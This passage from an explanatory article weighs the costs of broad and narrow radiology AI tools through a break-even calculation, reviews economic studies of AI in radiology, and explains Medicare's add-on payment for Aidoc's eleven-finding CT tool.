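Suppose the broad tool covers 14 findings for a licence of €100,000 a year with no charge per scan, integration costs €5,000 a year per tool, and checking costs €3,000 a year per finding. The broad tool then costs 100,000 + 5,000 + 14 × 3,000 = €147,000 a year. If a narrow tool's licence costs €20,000, near the low end of Kocak and colleagues' range, each narrow tool costs €28,000 a year. The costs are equal at 147,000 / 28,000 = 5.25 narrow tools, so the broad tool is cheaper if the hospital needs six or more of the 14 findings.

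The next table changes one or two of the assumptions at a time. Every figure in it is assumed except the €3 charge.

| Price of each narrow tool | Scans a year | Broad licence | Findings needed for the broad tool to be cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20,000 a year | Any | €100,000 | 6 |
| €20,000 a year | Any | €250,000 | 11 |
| €3 per scan | 20,000 | €100,000 | 3 |
| €3 per scan | 2,000 | €100,000 | 11 |

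With per-scan charges, whether the broad tool saves money depends most on the number of scans. A large hospital would save money if it needed at least three findings, and a small one if it needed at least eleven. The price of the broad licence matters about as much, but vendors seldom publish prices.

Integration matters less under these assumptions. If a platform let the hospital pay the €5,000 once for all its narrow tools, the break-even in the first row would rise only from six findings to seven. If the hospital could switch off unwanted findings and skip checking them, the break-even would fall to five. The formula assumes both kinds of tool are equally accurate. If they are not, the cost of a missed disease could easily outweigh a difference in licence fees.

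### What economic studies have found

Published studies offer little help in choosing between narrow and broad tools. Isabel Molwitz, a radiologist in Hamburg, and colleagues searched 1,879 AI studies published over nearly 15 years for evidence of AI's economic value in radiology. Only about 19 (1%) met their criteria by quantifying economic outcomes, according to RSNA's *Radiologists Urge Economic Realism in AI Adoption*. A tenth of those were modelling studies, which Molwitz says often show lower costs than real-world data.

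Whether the same software was worth its cost depended on the difficulty of the task, the number of examinations, the payment system, staff costs and how much a health system will pay for an extra year of healthy life. Molwitz gives the example of a model that pays for itself in a national screening programme but not in a small private practice. AI tended to be worth its cost in high-volume work such as screening for lung cancer or tuberculosis, and savings were most likely when it replaced scarce staff or reduced follow-up scans. The largest reported saving in lung cancer screening was $242 per patient, according to *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

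Molwitz and colleagues advise hospitals to choose fixed prices over pay-per-use contracts. This advice is consistent with the break-even example for large hospitals, but a small practice with few scans may spend less by paying per use.

Some of the clearest benefits came from reusing existing scans, such as measuring bone density or the risk of heart disease on a CT scan taken for another reason. This is encouraging for broad tools, which could look for many such signs at once. Software that tracks follow-up appointments also brought a benefit, because it leads to more paid scans. Those scans are income for the hospital but a cost for the insurer, so the result depends on whose budget the study counts.

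The RSNA's account mentions no study comparing a narrow tool with a broad one. Few such studies could exist yet, since the bundles for abdominal CT only began reaching the US market in late 2025.

The studies also tend to leave out the costs on which the two approaches differ most. The consultancy Hardian Health reviewed 31 economic studies of AI in radiology. Nearly all found their tool cost-effective, but fewer than half counted the cost of adopting it, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *The cost of AI, and finding its breakeven point*. A hospital pays much of that cost again with each narrow tool it adds, so leaving it out makes a collection of narrow tools look cheaper than it is. In another review, *The Health Economic Case for AI in Radiology*, only a third of the evaluations scored above 70 out of 100 on a checklist for reporting quality.

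Eliot Siegel, a radiologist at the University of Maryland who co-wrote a commentary on Molwitz's review, says economic models also leave out the costs of cybersecurity and staff training. He expects triage and basic lesion detection to become standard features of the software radiologists already use. If so, hospitals may eventually stop buying either kind of tool separately.

### Medicare's payment for Aidoc's bundle

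In the United States, Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, now pays part of the cost of one broad AI tool. Medicare normally pays a hospital a single amount for each inpatient stay, based on the diagnosis and how ill the patient is, so the hospital gets no extra money for using AI software. It makes temporary exceptions for some new technologies, and since 1 October 2026 a hospital that uses Aidoc's eleven-finding tool can receive up to $137.53 per case on top of the usual amount.

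*FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary* puts that maximum at 65% of the tool's average cost, which implies an average cost of about $212 per case. A hospital that received the full payment would therefore still pay about $74 of the average cost. Many cases will bring in less than the maximum, or nothing, because Medicare makes these payments only when a stay costs more than the standard amount.

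AuntMinnie's *CMS approves Medicare add-on payment for Aidoc CT triage AI* reports that the payment covers only inpatients in traditional fee-for-service Medicare and is due to last three years. It doesn't cover patients who have a CT scan in the emergency department and then go home, or patients with private insurance. The hospital runs the software on those patients' scans too, so the payment offsets only part of the licence fee.

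The cost of $212 per case may not be comparable with the €3 to €9 per study in the German experiment. Medicare's administrators acknowledge that a cost per case is hard to work out for software sold by subscription. If Aidoc divided each hospital's yearly fee by its number of inpatient cases, the result would overstate the cost per scan, because the software also reads other patients' scans.

Subscriptions also give hospitals an incentive to use the software on more patients, since each additional use costs almost nothing once the fixed fee is paid but may bring in up to $137.53. A hospital with an assumed subscription of $100,000 would recover the fee after 728 maximum payments and profit from any further ones. This could make the bundle cheaper for some hospitals than narrow tools that have no such payment, even if the bundle costs more to produce.

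Aidoc's tool has the FDA's Breakthrough designation, and devices with that status could apply by a route that did not require them to prove a substantial clinical improvement, so the approval is not evidence that the bundle helps patients. Medicare is closing this route to applications for fiscal 2028 onwards, and a competitor that applies for the same payment will then have to show that its software substantially improves diagnosis or treatment compared with what is already available.
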